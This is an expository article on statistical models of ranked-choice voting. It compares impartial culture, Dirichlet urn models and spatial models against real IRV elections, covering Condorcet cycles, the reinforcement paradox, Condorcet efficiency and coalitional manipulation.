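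An exact method can still give a wrong percentage if the final conversion is wrong. For the same runoff problem with four candidates, De Loera and colleagues report a 12.27% chance that the plurality winner loses the runoff. But multiplying their printed volume by 4! × 23!, as they describe, gives 24.55%. Schürmann got the same result by integrating over the grouped variables and confirmed it with a separate program.

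With five candidates, the calculation has 120 variables. De Loera and colleagues stopped their program after it had listed more than 12.5 million corners of the polytope. Schürmann reduced the problem to 8 variables, but the polynomial then had degree 112, which the software of 2012 could not handle. *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections* (2021) extended volume calculations to elections of this size.

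### Measuring a cone under impartial culture

Under IC, profiles are not equally likely, so counting them is not enough to compute a probability. For large electorates, the central limit theorem gives an approximation. Each ranking has an expected count of n/6, where n is the number of voters. The six deviations from this value, each divided by √n, add up to zero, so they lie in a five-dimensional space. As n grows, their distribution in that space approaches a normal distribution that is the same in every direction from the centre.

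Whether A beats B depends only on the signs of certain sums of these deviations, so doubling every deviation doesn't change the result. The points at which A is the Condorcet winner therefore form a cone with its tip at the centre. Because the distribution is the same in every direction, the probability that A is the Condorcet winner is the fraction of all directions that lie inside the cone.

For a Condorcet winner, the cone is a wedge whose size depends only on the angle between its two boundaries. A's margins against B and C move together on the four rankings that put A first or last, and in opposite directions on the other two. Their correlation is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 1/3, and the angle of the wedge is arccos(−1/3), about 109.5 degrees. Dividing by 360 gives a 30.4% probability that A is the Condorcet winner. The three candidates' wedges cover 91.23% of directions, and the remaining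 8.77% is the limiting probability of the paradox. Scholars cite Guilbaud for this value. The probability converges fairly quickly, and with 199 voters its exact value is 8.73%.

When an event has more conditions, its cone has more boundaries, and a single angle no longer describes it. Merlin, Tataru and Valognes (2000), in *On the likelihood of Condorcet's profiles*, calculated how often every rule that awards points by rank elects the same candidate while a different candidate is the Condorcet winner. This event requires six inequalities, and its cone cuts out a four-dimensional region on the surface of a sphere. Schläfli's formula gives the rate at which the volume of such a region changes as the angles between its faces change.

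Merlin and colleagues started from plurality voting, for which Gehrlein and Fishburn had already found that a Condorcet winner exists but loses in 22.15% of elections. They then required a second rule to elect the same candidate as plurality, and gradually raised its points for second place from zero to the same as for first place. When first and second place earn equal points, agreement between the two rules guarantees that every points rule in between also agrees. By integrating Schläfli's formula over this change in points, they found that a Condorcet winner exists but loses under all of these rules in 1.81% of elections.

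The cone method requires inequalities that become equalities when all rankings have equal support. "A beats B" meets this condition, but "A has a majority of first choices" doesn't, because equal support gives A only a third of first choices.

### Exact results at other values of α

Although McCune and Wilson know of no exact technique for finite α other than 1, such techniques do exist for many values. For a small electorate, adding up the urn's profile probabilities gives an exact answer at any α. With three voters and three candidates, the two cyclic profiles together have probability

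α² / ((6α + 1)(3α + 1)),

which is 1/28 at α = 1 and approaches 1/18 under IC. But adding up profiles one by one is impractical for 1,001 voters, who can produce about 8.5 trillion of them.

For large electorates, the probabilities are easiest to compute when α is a whole number. The Dirichlet density is then a polynomial, since every share has the exponent α − 1. At α = 2, it is 11! × p₁p₂p₃p₄p₅p₆. The event is the same polytope as at α = 1, so its probability is the integral of the density over that polytope. LattE integrale and NmzIntegrate, the extension of Normaliz that Bruns and Söger describe, compute such integrals exactly. Their published voting examples use α = 1, where polynomials arise only from grouping, but both programs accept any polynomial with rational coefficients.

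The frequency of majorities provides a test. Let x be A's first-choice share. Bruns and Söger give a formula for the integral of a product of powers over a simplex. Applied to the two rankings with A first, it gives x³/3!, and applied to the other four it gives (1 − x)⁷/7!. The probability that A has a majority at α = 2 is therefore

[11! / (3! × 7!)] × ∫ x³(1 − x)⁷ dx, for x from 1/2 to 1.

The bracket is 1,320 and the result is 29/256, the same as from the coin-toss argument.

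The comparison of gaps also extends beyond α = 1. At α = 2, |Y − Z| is smaller than g with probability 1 − (1 + g/2)e^(−g), and |X − W| has density (g³/48 + g²/8 + 5g/16 + 5/16)e^(−g). The probability that |X − W| is larger is 79/128, so each candidate is the Condorcet winner with probability 79/256. The same calculation at other values gives this table for large electorates:

| α | Exact probability of the Condorcet paradox | Percentage |
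|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 − 3/π | 4.51% |
| 1 | 1/16 | 6.25% |
| 2 | 19/256 | 7.42% |
| 3 | 5,149/65,536 | 7.86% |
| ∞ (IC) | 1 − 3 arccos(−1/3)/(2π) | 8.77% |

At α = 1/2, the density contains square roots, so software built for polynomials can't handle it directly. The probability is still exact, but it involves π instead of being a fraction.

The probability of the reinforcement paradox should also be feasible to compute exactly when α is a small whole number. McCune and Wilson's conditions for the paradox are linear inequalities in the six counts, and the density is a polynomial of degree 6(α − 1), which is 6 at α = 2 and 12 at α = 3. Bruns and Söger integrated a polynomial of degree 18 in six variables in about half a second, although their polytope needed only three simplices. The work increases quickly with α because, after the change of variables for each simplex, the polynomial can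 have 462 terms at α = 2, about 5 million at α = 10 and 1.4 billion at α = 30. Simulation takes about the same time at every α, so it remains the sensible choice for large values.

Some quantities need neither simulation nor whole-number parameters. Stolicki and Boratyn calculate the average share of the first, second and later candidates by numerical integration in one dimension, which works at any α. For three candidates, the leader's average first-choice share is

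[1/(6α)] × ∫ (1 − F(x)³) dx, for x from 0 to infinity,

where F(x) is the probability that a gamma number with shape 2α is below x. At α = 1, the integral has an exact value, and the leader's average share is 347/648, or 53.5%.

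## Which findings about voting rules depend on the parameter?

More elections have a majority candidate when α is lower, so the reinforcement paradox, the Condorcet paradox and the election of unpopular candidates become rarer. Lowering α can also change which rule performs better. Under impartial culture (IC), the Borda count elects the Condorcet winner more often than plurality voting, which elects the candidate with the most first choices, but plurality does better when α is small. Other results hold at every α. IRV never elects a candidate who would lose to every rival head to head, and in three-candidate elections it resists manipulation by groups of voters better than the rules researchers have compared it with.

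### The reinforcement paradox

McCune and Wilson call an election susceptible to the reinforcement paradox if there is any way to split its ballots into two groups so that a losing candidate would win both. One of their examples is the 2022 election for Alaska's Senate District E, which Cathy Giessel won against Roger Holland and Roselynn Cacy. They found a split in which Holland wins both parts:

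| Ballots | First choices (Giessel, Holland, Cacy) | Eliminated | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16,709 | 5,653, 5,535, 5,521 | Cacy | Giessel 7,883, Holland 5,953 |
| Part with 1,614 | 624, 504, 486 | Cacy | Holland 737, Giessel 735 |
| Part with 15,095 | 5,029, 5,031, 5,035 | Giessel | Holland 6,887, Cacy 6,337 |

Holland can win both parts but lose the full election only because IRV eliminates different candidates in the two parts. If IRV eliminated Cacy in both, the vote totals from the two last rounds would add up to those in the last round of the full election, so Holland would also lead there. Another split makes Cacy the winner of both parts.

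An election can easily meet this definition, because a single suitable split is enough and the voters in each part need not have anything in common, such as living in the same area. Plassmann and Tideman used a more demanding test, as did Courtin and colleagues. They generated two separate elections and counted how often the same candidate won both but lost when the ballots were combined.

The next table uses McCune and Wilson's simulations with 1,001 voters. The last two columns include only elections without a majority candidate.

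| α | Susceptible, all elections | Susceptible, no majority candidate | Candidate with fewest first choices could win both parts, no majority candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 35.9% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 24.7% | 56.8% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 42.0% | 63.9% | 23.4% |
| 3 | 53.7% | 68.6% | 30.3% |
| 10 | 85.6% | 86.9% | 63.9% |
| 30 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 94.4% |
| ∞ (IC) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Between α = 0.1 and α = 2, susceptible elections become 33 times as common, mostly because fewer elections have a majority candidate. Elections without one become 19 times as common, while the share of them that are susceptible rises by a factor of only 1.8. Above α = 10, almost no elections have a majority candidate, so the remaining increase comes from closer races.

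The rate reaches 100% under IC because an even split of the rankings easily meets the conditions for the paradox. Suppose A wins, B is the other finalist and IRV eliminates C first. In a large electorate, B could win both parts of some split exactly when two inequalities hold:

- B's first choices plus the C>B>A ballots outnumber A's first choices.
- B's first choices plus the A>B>C and C>B>A ballots outnumber the A>C>B and C>A>B ballots.

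If every ranking has a sixth of the voters, the totals are 3/6 against 2/6 in the first inequality and 4/6 against 2/6 in the second, and small departures from an even split don't reverse either inequality. The conditions for C to win both parts also hold at an even split, but they are harder to meet when the split is uneven. C needs at least a quarter of all first choices, and when α is small the third candidate seldom has that many. B can win both parts even if C has almost no first choices.

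Two models can produce majority candidates about equally often and still differ in how often their elections are susceptible. In McCune and Wilson's one-dimensional spatial model, about 42% of elections have no majority candidate, close to the 44% at α = 1. Of the elections without a majority candidate, 40% are susceptible in the spatial model, compared with 57% at α = 1. Either loser could win both parts of some split in 0.01% of all elections in the spatial model and 3.9% at α = 1.

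### The Condorcet paradox

For three candidates and a large electorate, the earlier comparison of gamma numbers gives the probability of a cycle at any α as a single average:

P(cycle) = (3/π) × E[arcsin √b] − 1/2,

where E denotes the average over a random number b that follows Beta(α, 2α).

| α | Cycles, all elections | Cycles, no majority candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 24% |
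| 0.5 | 4.5% | 18% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 14% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 11% |
| 10 | 8.5% | 8.6% |
| ∞ (IC) | 8.8% | 8.8% |

The two columns move in opposite directions over most of the range. Cycles are rare at small α only because majorities are common. When α is very small and no candidate has a majority, almost all votes go to three rankings, one for each candidate's supporters. Each group of supporters has two possible second choices, so there are eight equally likely combinations, two of which produce cycles.

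Could some other model produce more cycles than IC? Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved that none can under these conditions:

- There are three candidates.
- Every voter draws a ranking independently from the same fixed probabilities, which they call a culture. Rankings may contain ties.
- The number of voters goes to infinity.
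- The culture is not itself cyclic. If its probabilities favour A over B, or leave them level, and do the same for B over C, they must not favour C over A.

The proof has two steps. First, if the culture favours one candidate of a pair, a large enough electorate will almost certainly favour the same candidate. Cycles therefore keep a positive probability only if the culture favours neither candidate in any of the three pairs. Second, among such cultures, the one that makes the six strict rankings equally likely gives the most cycles. Adding voters who are indifferent between all three candidates makes no difference.

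The theorem does not apply to a fixed number of voters. Suppose A>B>C has a probability just above one half, while B>C>A and C>A>B share the rest equally. This culture is not cyclic, since it favours A over both others and B over C. But whenever fewer than half the sampled voters cast A>B>C, C beats A and there is usually a cycle. Tsetlin and colleagues show that for any given number of voters, such a culture can bring the probability of a cycle as close to one half as desired.

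The theorem also does not cover the Dirichlet model at finite α, which draws a new culture for each election. In a large electorate the majorities follow the drawn shares, so a cycle occurs when those shares are themselves cyclic, which is the case the theorem excludes. All the Dirichlet values in the table are below the IC value, but another model that draws the shares at random can exceed it. Tsetlin and colleagues mention the "maximal culture", which draws the number of voters for each ranking independently from a uniform distribution and has a cycle probability of at least 11/120, or 9.2%.

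The theorem also weakens a common argument for new models, that they produce fewer cycles. Any change to IC that meets the theorem's conditions reduces cycles, whether or not it is realistic, so a lower rate is weak evidence for the particular change that produced it. For example, Jones and colleagues had found that letting voters rank candidates equally cut the frequency of cycles from 8.8% to 5.6%, and they saw this as support for a more realistic account of preferences.

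A more homogeneous electorate can have more cycles. An electorate divided equally between A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B always has a cycle, even though it is more homogeneous than one divided equally between all six rankings. The chance that two voters have the same ranking is 1/3 in the first electorate and 1/6 in the second. Fishburn and Gehrlein showed that the most general restriction that guarantees fewer cycles as homogeneity rises is the "dual culture", in which each ranking is as likely as its exact reverse. They also averaged over every way of assigning the same six probabilities to the six rankings, and still found exceptions for every odd number of voters from three upwards.

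### How often rules elect the Condorcet winner

A rule's Condorcet efficiency is how often it elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Some rules always do so by design, so their efficiency is 100% at every α. For other rules, the effect of α varies.

McCabe-Dansted and Slinko, in *Exploratory Analysis of Similarities Between Common Social Choice Rules*, compared 26 rules on urn elections with five candidates and 85 voters, using 10,000 elections at each setting. Their homogeneity parameter is 1/A, where A is the total concentration. With five candidates, impartial anonymous culture (IAC) has A = 120, so it lies between the first two columns of figures.

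| Rule | IC | A = 25 | A = 10 | A = 5 | A = 2 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 88.7% | 90.1% | 91.0% | 91.9% | 94.9% | 97.5% |
| Borda count | 84.9% | 85.2% | 84.9% | 83.7% | 84.7% | 87.4% |
| Plurality | 58.7% | 68.6% | 74.9% | 81.5% | 89.8% | 94.9% |
| Antiplurality (fewest last places wins) | 53.1% | 45.6% | 40.6% | 37.8% | 36.1% | 45.2% |

Plurality is 26 percentage points behind the Borda count under IC, but 5 points ahead at A = 2. It improves partly because voters agree more, which makes the election easy to decide. Even a dictatorship of the first voter elects the Condorcet winner 71% of the time at A = 1, compared with 24% under IC. Condorcet winners are also more common when voters have similar preferences. In a separate set of elections with 25 voters, they existed in 76% of cases under IC and 95% at A = 1.

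The same reversal occurs with three candidates. In a large electorate under IC, the Borda count has an efficiency of 90% and plurality 76%, and Merlin and colleagues report that no rule that awards points by rank does better than Borda. At α = 1, the efficiencies are 91% and 88%. Plurality overtakes Borda at some smaller α because it always elects a majority candidate, while the Borda count sometimes doesn't. If 60% of voters cast A>B>C and 40% cast B>C>A, A has a majority, but B wins the Borda count by 140 points to 120 per hundred voters. As α approaches zero, the probability of such two-bloc elections falls in proportion to α. Plurality fails only when nobody has a majority, and the probability of that falls faster, in proportion to α².

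Merlin and colleagues also write that Condorcet efficiency increases with homogeneity in the urn model. In the table, this holds for IRV and plurality but not for antiplurality, and the Borda count's efficiency barely changes. McCabe-Dansted and Slinko say they cannot explain why efficiency sometimes falls and then rises for antiplurality and Borda. For antiplurality, the fall probably happens because its votes contain little information about first place. If nearly everyone casts A>B>C>D>E, only E has many last-place votes, and a few stray ballots decide between the other four. The later rise may happen because the researchers broke ties using the first voter's ranking, and in a very homogeneous electorate that voter usually belongs to the largest bloc.

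Testing only under IC can completely hide differences between rules. The Coombs rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places, and stops when someone has a majority of first choices. The exhaustive rule in the same study continues until one candidate is left. Under IC, the two rules chose the same winner in all 10,000 elections, because majorities appear too late to matter. But at A = 1, Coombs had an efficiency of 99.9% and the exhaustive rule 97.9%.

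IRV and plurality, by contrast, agree more often as voters' rankings become more alike. Coleman, Higinbotham and Arroyo, in *Potential for Concordance between Plurality and Instant-Runoff Election Algorithms*, simulated a million three-candidate elections and grouped them by the sum of the squares of each ranking's share of voters. The two rules chose the same winner about 75% of the time when ballots were spread most evenly, and always when the sum exceeded one half. When the sum is that high, more than half the voters must share one ranking, so their first choice wins under both rules.

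### Manipulation by coalitions

A coalition can manipulate an election if its members all prefer another candidate to the winner and could elect that candidate by changing their ballots while everyone else votes as before. Suppose A wins a plurality election with 40% of first choices, against 35% for B and 25% for C. If C's supporters all prefer B to A, they can elect B by voting for B instead.

Lepelley and Valognes (2003), in *Voting Rules, Manipulability and Social Homogeneity*, calculated how often coalitions could manipulate eight rules in three-candidate elections. The ranking of the rules by vulnerability can depend strongly on homogeneity, but the Hare method (IRV) is the least vulnerable at every level of homogeneity.

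A calculation for four voting rules in large electorates illustrates both findings. Wilson and Pritchard computed the Borda figure at α = 1, and the other figures come from working out when a coalition can succeed.

| Rule | IC | α = 1 | α approaching 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 17% | 11% | 0% |
| Plurality | 100% | 29% | 0% |
| Borda count | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Antiplurality | 50% | 52% | 60% |

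Under plurality with three candidates, a coalition can replace the winner A with B if more voters prefer B to A than rank A first. When the rankings are evenly split, half the voters prefer B to A and only a third rank A first, so manipulation is almost always possible under IC. Manipulation is impossible when a majority ranks A first, so it disappears as α approaches zero.

Antiplurality remains vulnerable to strategic voting even when voters nearly all agree. If almost everyone casts A>B>C, few voters rank A or B last, and B may win by a few ballots. Nearly all voters would then prefer A and could elect A by ranking B last. This is why antiplurality, which is less vulnerable than plurality under IC, is more vulnerable at α = 1.

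Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, explains IRV's advantage with the Super Condorcet Winner, a candidate who has more than the average number of first choices in every possible set of remaining candidates. With three candidates, this is a Condorcet winner with more than a third of first choices. A coalition can defeat such a candidate only by getting them eliminated in some round, but the voters outside the coalition keep the candidate above average in every round, so the candidate is never last. With three candidates and a large electorate, a Super Condorcet Winner exists in 83% of elections under IC and 89% at α = 1.

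Durand studied a model called Perturbed Culture instead of the Dirichlet family. Each voter independently casts one favoured ranking with probability θ, and otherwise picks a ranking at random. At θ = 0 this is IC. For any larger θ, the favoured ranking's first choice is the true front-runner, and chance variation matters less and less as the electorate grows. The probability of manipulation therefore goes to 1 or to 0, depending on whether θ is below or above a critical value. With m candidates, the critical values are:

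- (m − 2)/(3m − 2) for plurality
- (m − 3)/(5m − 3) for a runoff between the top two candidates, with at least three candidates
- 0 for IRV

With four candidates, a large plurality election is almost always open to manipulation if θ is below 20%, and a two-round election if θ is below about 6%. IRV is almost immune whenever θ is above zero.

The Dirichlet model has no such sudden change, since its ranking shares vary from one election to the next even when the electorate is very large. Some draws allow manipulation and others don't, so at any finite α the share of elections in which IRV can be manipulated settles between 0 and 1 as the electorate grows. Durand's result is therefore about a small, consistent preference for one ranking, whereas lowering α makes voters more alike without favouring any ranking in advance. IRV does best in both models, so its advantage does not depend on which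 kind of homogeneity is used.

### Electing the least popular candidate

At any α, IRV cannot elect the candidate with the fewest first choices, who goes out in the first round. It also can't elect a candidate who loses to every rival head to head, because that candidate would lose the last round. In their 2026 study, McCune and Wilson looked at other definitions of the least popular candidate that IRV can satisfy. They calculated how often it elects such a candidate in large three-candidate elections:

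| Least popular candidate | IAC (α = 1) | IC |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest Borda score | 1.78% | 2.81% |
| Last under Bucklin voting | 4.99% | 7.18% |
| Most last places | 6.38% | 7.18% |

Bucklin voting elects a majority candidate if there is one. Otherwise it adds each candidate's second choices to their first choices, and the candidate with the lowest total finishes last. With complete ballots, this is the candidate with the most last places. The bottom two rows are therefore the same under IC, where a large electorate almost never has a majority candidate. They differ at α = 1 because a majority candidate can also have the most last places, for example if 55% of voters rank A first and the other 45% all rank A last.

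The spatial structure of preferences can matter more than α here. McCune and Wilson prove that in a one-dimensional spatial model with complete ballots, IRV cannot elect a candidate who fits either of the last two definitions. The Dirichlet family allows these outcomes at every positive α.

McCune and Wilson regard IC as a worst case, and its rates are higher in every row because its nearly tied elections have no majority candidates. A majority candidate can't have the lowest Borda score or finish last under Bucklin voting, so at α = 1 these outcomes all come from the 44% of elections without a majority. In those elections, IRV elects the candidate with the lowest Borda score 4.1% of the time and the Bucklin loser 11.4% of the time. Both rates are higher than under IC, so when nobody has a majority, an unpopular winner is more likely at α = 1.

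## Do real elections fit any value of the parameter?

No single α fits the real elections that McCune and Wilson studied. A value that matches their share of elections without a majority candidate produces nearly twice as many reinforcement paradoxes as the real elections contain, and a mixture of values does worse. The main reason is probably that the Dirichlet family treats the six rankings as unrelated labels. Real voters with different first choices often agree on a second choice, because candidates differ in ideology and in general popularity.

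### What the model predicts about rankings

The model makes every candidate equally strong on average. If A, B and C are arbitrary labels, no data can contradict this, since shuffling the labels would make it true of any collection of elections. We can test it only when the labels mean something, for example if A is always the incumbent.

The model also fixes the correlation between any two ranking shares at −1/5, whatever α is. The six shares add up to 1, so the variance of their sum is zero. That variance is the sum of six equal variances and 30 equal covariances (15 pairs, each counted twice), so each covariance must be −1/5 of a variance. Real shares also add up to 1, so with shuffled labels their correlations would average −1/5 too. Therefore, only the prediction that every pair has the same correlation can be tested against real elections.

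Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House shows how ideology breaks this pattern. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. Suppose a collection consisted entirely of elections with the same ranking shares as this one, with the labels A, B and C assigned at random each time. Using only the ballots that list a second choice, the correlations with A>B>C would be:

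| Relation to A>B>C | Ranking | Dirichlet model, any α | Elections like Alaska's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same first choice | A>C>B | −0.20 | −0.93 |
| Same last choice | B>A>C | −0.20 | 0.29 |
| Exact reverse | C>B>A | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| Every candidate in a different place | B>C>A, C>A>B | −0.20 each | −0.40 each |

Most supporters of Peltola and of Palin put Begich second, so the two most common rankings were exact opposites. A popular candidate, by contrast, adds votes to both rankings that start with that candidate, which raises the correlation between them. In a large collection of elections, the effects of ideology and popularity on that correlation could cancel out, so researchers would need to check all four kinds of pairs of rankings.

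A third check is how each candidate's supporters divide on their second choice. In the model, the split among A's supporters follows Beta(α, α), independently of how many supporters A has and of how B's and C's supporters split. But if B stands between A and C ideologically, nearly all of A's and C's supporters will rank B second, while B's own supporters will divide. The size of each group will also be related to its split, because a candidate in the middle loses first choices to both sides. McCune and Wilson point out that in one-dimensional spatial models, the central candidate often has the fewest first choices.

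They print full ballot counts for several elections. The next table covers four of these elections and again leaves out ballots that rank only one candidate.

| Election | Most common second choice | Share of each rival's supporters | Split of own supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Senate District E, 2022 | Giessel | 92%, 84% | 61–39 |
| Alaska special US House, 2022 | Begich | 90%, 91% | 64–36 |
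| Portland, Maine, commissioner, 2021 (last three candidates) | Chann | 88%, 92% | 64–36 |
| Minneapolis Ward 7, 2023 | Cashman | 71%, 73% | 54–46 |

In each of the first three elections, one candidate was the second choice of at least 84% of each rival's supporters, but that candidate's own supporters split their second choices no more unevenly than 64 to 36. A large α makes the strong agreement unlikely, and a small α makes the fairly even split unlikely. The chance that some candidate meets both conditions peaks at about 4%, near α = 0.3. This isn't a formal test, because the thresholds come from the same elections, and McCune and Wilson chose them as examples of the reinforcement paradox.

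The Minneapolis election fits the model better. The third candidate, Foxworth, had only 3.6% of first choices but was the second choice of 46% of the Cashman supporters who listed a second candidate.

### Majorities and paradoxes in 416 elections

McCune and Wilson collected 416 IRV elections with at least three candidates: 331 from American politics, 27 from the American Psychological Association and 58 from Scottish local government. Of these, 132 had exactly three candidates. For the other 284, they ran IRV until three candidates remained and analysed the resulting ballots.

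The table below gives the share of these elections that had no majority candidate and the share that were susceptible to a reinforcement paradox. The α next to each share is the value at which the Dirichlet model gives the same share. The middle row comes from subtracting the three-candidate elections from the total.

| Elections | Number | No majority | Matching α | Susceptible | Matching α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
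| Exactly three candidates | 132 | 48.5% | 1.2 | 14.4% | 0.6 |
| Reduced to three candidates | 284 | 73.9% | 2.6 | 29.6% | 1.2 |
| All | 416 | 65.9% | 2.0 | 24.8% | 1.0 |

In every row, the α that matches the majority rate is about twice the α that matches the paradox rate. For the three-candidate elections, the value that matches the majority rate implies that about 28% should be susceptible, twice the real figure. (One passage in the paper counts 254 elections without a majority candidate instead of 274. That would lower the 2.0 in the last row to about 1.7, which is still well above 1.0.)

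McCune and Wilson suggest α = 0.6 as the best approximation for the three-candidate elections, arguing that winners in these elections are stronger than at α = 1. But a candidate had a majority in 52% of the elections, compared with 56% at α = 1 and about 71% at α = 0.6, so by this measure the winners were slightly weaker than at α = 1.

They also find that impartial anonymous culture (IAC) is a decent approximation for all 416 elections. Its paradox rate is 24.9%, close to the real 24.8%, but this is because two errors cancel out. IAC has too few elections without a majority candidate (44% instead of 66%), and too many of those are susceptible (57% instead of 38%).

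The mismatch is unlikely to be due to chance. At α = 2, which gives the right majority rate for the full collection, about 175 of the 274 elections without a majority candidate should be susceptible. Only 103 are, which is about nine standard deviations lower than expected if the elections are independent.

The majority rates suggest that α differs from one election to another, since matching them takes an α of about 1.8 for the American political elections, 2.6 for the Psychological Association and 3.5 for Scotland. But mixing values of α makes the predicted paradox rate fit worse. The real elections have fewer paradoxes than a single α matched to their majority rate predicts, and a mixture predicts even more, because as α rises, the paradox rate increases faster and faster relative to the share of elections without a majority. If half of all elections had α = 0.5 and half had α = 3, about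 52% would have no majority candidate and 33% would be susceptible to a paradox, compared with about 31% under a single α with the same majority rate.

Ballots that rank only one candidate explain part of the gap. They made up 45% of the ballots in Alaska's Senate District E. When McCune and Wilson add these ballots to IAC as three extra ballot types, the susceptible share of elections without a majority candidate falls from 57% to 45%. To produce majority candidates as often as the 416 real elections did, the model would need a parameter of about 1.3 for each of the nine ballot types. If paradoxes become more common as this parameter rises, as they do with complete ballots, the model would predict a susceptible share above 45%, compared with 38% in the real elections. The remaining gap is much smaller, so a comparison that ignores partial ballots understates how well the Dirichlet family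 fits real elections.

Another mismatch concerns which losing candidates could win both parts of a split. In all 30 real elections where the candidate with the fewest first choices could do so, the runner-up could too. This happens in only 59% of comparable cases at α = 1 and 77% at α = 2. McCune and Wilson think the likely reason is that real runners-up tend to be much stronger than third-placed candidates. They also resampled each election 1,000 times to see how much the result depends on the particular ballots. The pattern failed in 1,277 of the 416,000 resampled elections, where only the third-placed candidate could win both parts.

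IRV also agrees with head-to-head results more often in the American elections than the model predicts. It failed to elect a Condorcet winner in only two of the 331, the Alaska special House election and the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. In the Dirichlet model at α = 1, IRV eliminates a Condorcet winner in 17/576 (about 3%) of large three-candidate elections, which would be about ten of the 331.

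### Models that place voters and candidates in a space

In spatial models, voters rank candidates by distance, which gives the rankings a structure that the Dirichlet family lacks. McCune and Wilson tried three one-dimensional versions. In the first, voters and candidates come from a single bell curve. In the second, they come from two equal bell curves centred at −2 and 2, to represent a polarised electorate. The third gives the left-hand curve 50% more weight. The next table compares these models with the 132 real three-candidate elections.

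| Elections | No majority | Susceptible, all elections | Susceptible, no majority | Either loser could win both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, exactly three candidates | 48.5% | 14.4% | 29.7% | 5.3% |
| Dirichlet, α = 1 | 43.8% | 24.9% | 56.8% | 4.0% |
| Spatial, one peak | 42% | 16.6% | 40.1% | 0.01% |
| Spatial, two equal peaks | 49% | 16.7% | 34.1% | 0.02% |
| Spatial, two unequal peaks | 43% | 11.5% | 26.5% | 0.05% |

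The model with two equal peaks comes close to both the majority rate and the paradox rate, which no value of α does. McCune and Wilson conclude that the one-dimensional models underestimate how often paradoxes occur overall. That is true for the full collection of 416 elections, but two of the three models slightly overestimate the paradox rate for elections with exactly three candidates.

The last column shows that one-dimensional models almost never produce an election in which either loser could win both parts, although seven of the 132 real elections were like this. A one-dimensional model also implies that nobody ranks the central candidate last. That rule describes most voters but is too strict, since 6% of voters who listed a second choice in the Alaska House election ranked Begich, the central candidate, last.

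In *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections* (2012), Tideman and Plassmann asked how often events such as majority cycles occur in actual elections. Theorists had studied this question with various statistical models. For their 2014 simulations, Plassmann and Tideman chose a two-dimensional spatial model, which allows all six rankings of three candidates, because it could reproduce the distribution of observed ballots. They did not argue that it explains how voters think.

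In their model, voters' positions form a circular bell-shaped cloud. For each pair of candidates, a line marks the points equally far from both. The three lines meet at a single point and divide the plane into six sectors. All voters in a sector rank the candidates the same way, so each ranking's share is the share of voters in its sector. If the lines meet at the centre of the cloud and the sectors have equal angles, all six shares are equal, which is impartial culture (IC). Moving the meeting point away from the centre makes some rankings more common, but the rankings in neighbouring sectors still differ by only one swap of adjacent candidates.

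Plassmann and Tideman set the distribution of that distance and of the angles from real election data. They draw the angles from a Dirichlet distribution with a total concentration of about 73.5. This distribution divides up angles instead of voters, so its parameter can't be compared with α.

In large electorates, their model produces a majority cycle in about 0.085% of elections, compared with 6.25% at α = 1. The Dirichlet family can reach such a low rate only when α is very small. At such values, about a quarter of elections without a majority candidate have a cycle, so a rate of 0.085% means that only about one election in 300 lacks a majority candidate. Nearly half of McCune and Wilson's three-candidate elections lacked one. A small α therefore makes cycles rare only by making almost every election uncompetitive, while real elections can be competitive and still produce few cycles.

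### The dispute over impartial culture

Michel Regenwetter, Bernard Grofman and their colleagues object to IC both as a description of voters and as a source of predictions. Their theorem on cycles shows that IC is close to a worst case, so frequent cycles under IC are not evidence that cycles are common in real elections. In *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences* (2010), Gehrlein and Lepelley name the group's 2006 book *Behavioral Social Choice* and a 2008 paper by Tideman and Plassmann as the most notable studies to find that most real elections look nothing like IC or IAC.

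Gehrlein and Lepelley accept this finding and consider it unsurprising. They argue that the simple models were never meant to describe real elections, and that they are useful for showing which outcomes are rare. Under IC and IAC, neither of two given candidates has an expected advantage over the other, so close head-to-head results are more likely than in most real elections. This should exaggerate the frequency of paradoxes that involve pairwise majorities. If such a paradox is rare under these models, it should be even rarer in practice.

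One of Gehrlein and Lepelley's examples is a candidate who wins under plurality voting but would lose to both rivals head to head. Among large three-candidate elections with a Condorcet winner, this happens in 3.7% under IC and 3.0% under IAC. Condorcet discovered another problem they consider, which is that sometimes no points rule can elect the Condorcet winner, however many points it gives for second place. The rate is about 1.2% under IAC. They conclude that neither problem seriously threatens ordinary elections with few candidates.

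Evidence from real preferences supports this argument in at least one case. Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016), in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, studied rules that always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. When there isn't, some of these rules can elect a candidate who loses to every rival. This paradox occurred in at most 2.2% of elections in any of their models. That maximum was for MaxiMin, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, with four candidates and only three voters under IAC. They found no case of the paradox in a public library of preference data or in millions of elections constructed from film ratings.

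A high rate under IC or IAC is harder to interpret. Brandt and colleagues also studied how often removing losing candidates changes the winner. With four candidates and 1,000 voters under IAC, this happens in 33% of elections for the Borda count and 9% for the Copeland rule, which compares candidates by their head-to-head wins. If IAC is a worst case, the real rates could be anywhere below these figures. They therefore used other models and data as well, and found that the problem depends on the voting rule and the number of voters. The reinforcement paradox is a more extreme example. Its rate under IC is 100%, which places no limit on how common it is in real elections.

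The argument also depends on the simple model being a worst case for the particular problem, which isn't always true. Gehrlein and Lepelley's own figures include exceptions. A rule that gives 1 point for first place and 0.7 for second elects a candidate who would lose to both rivals in 0.46% of elections under IC but 0.61% under IAC. In 7.2% of the 416 real elections, either loser could win both parts of some split, compared with only 4.0% under IAC, so IAC isn't an upper bound for that outcome. Gehrlein and Lepelley limit their argument to paradoxes involving pairwise majorities, so this last example doesn't refute it, but it does show why they need that limit.

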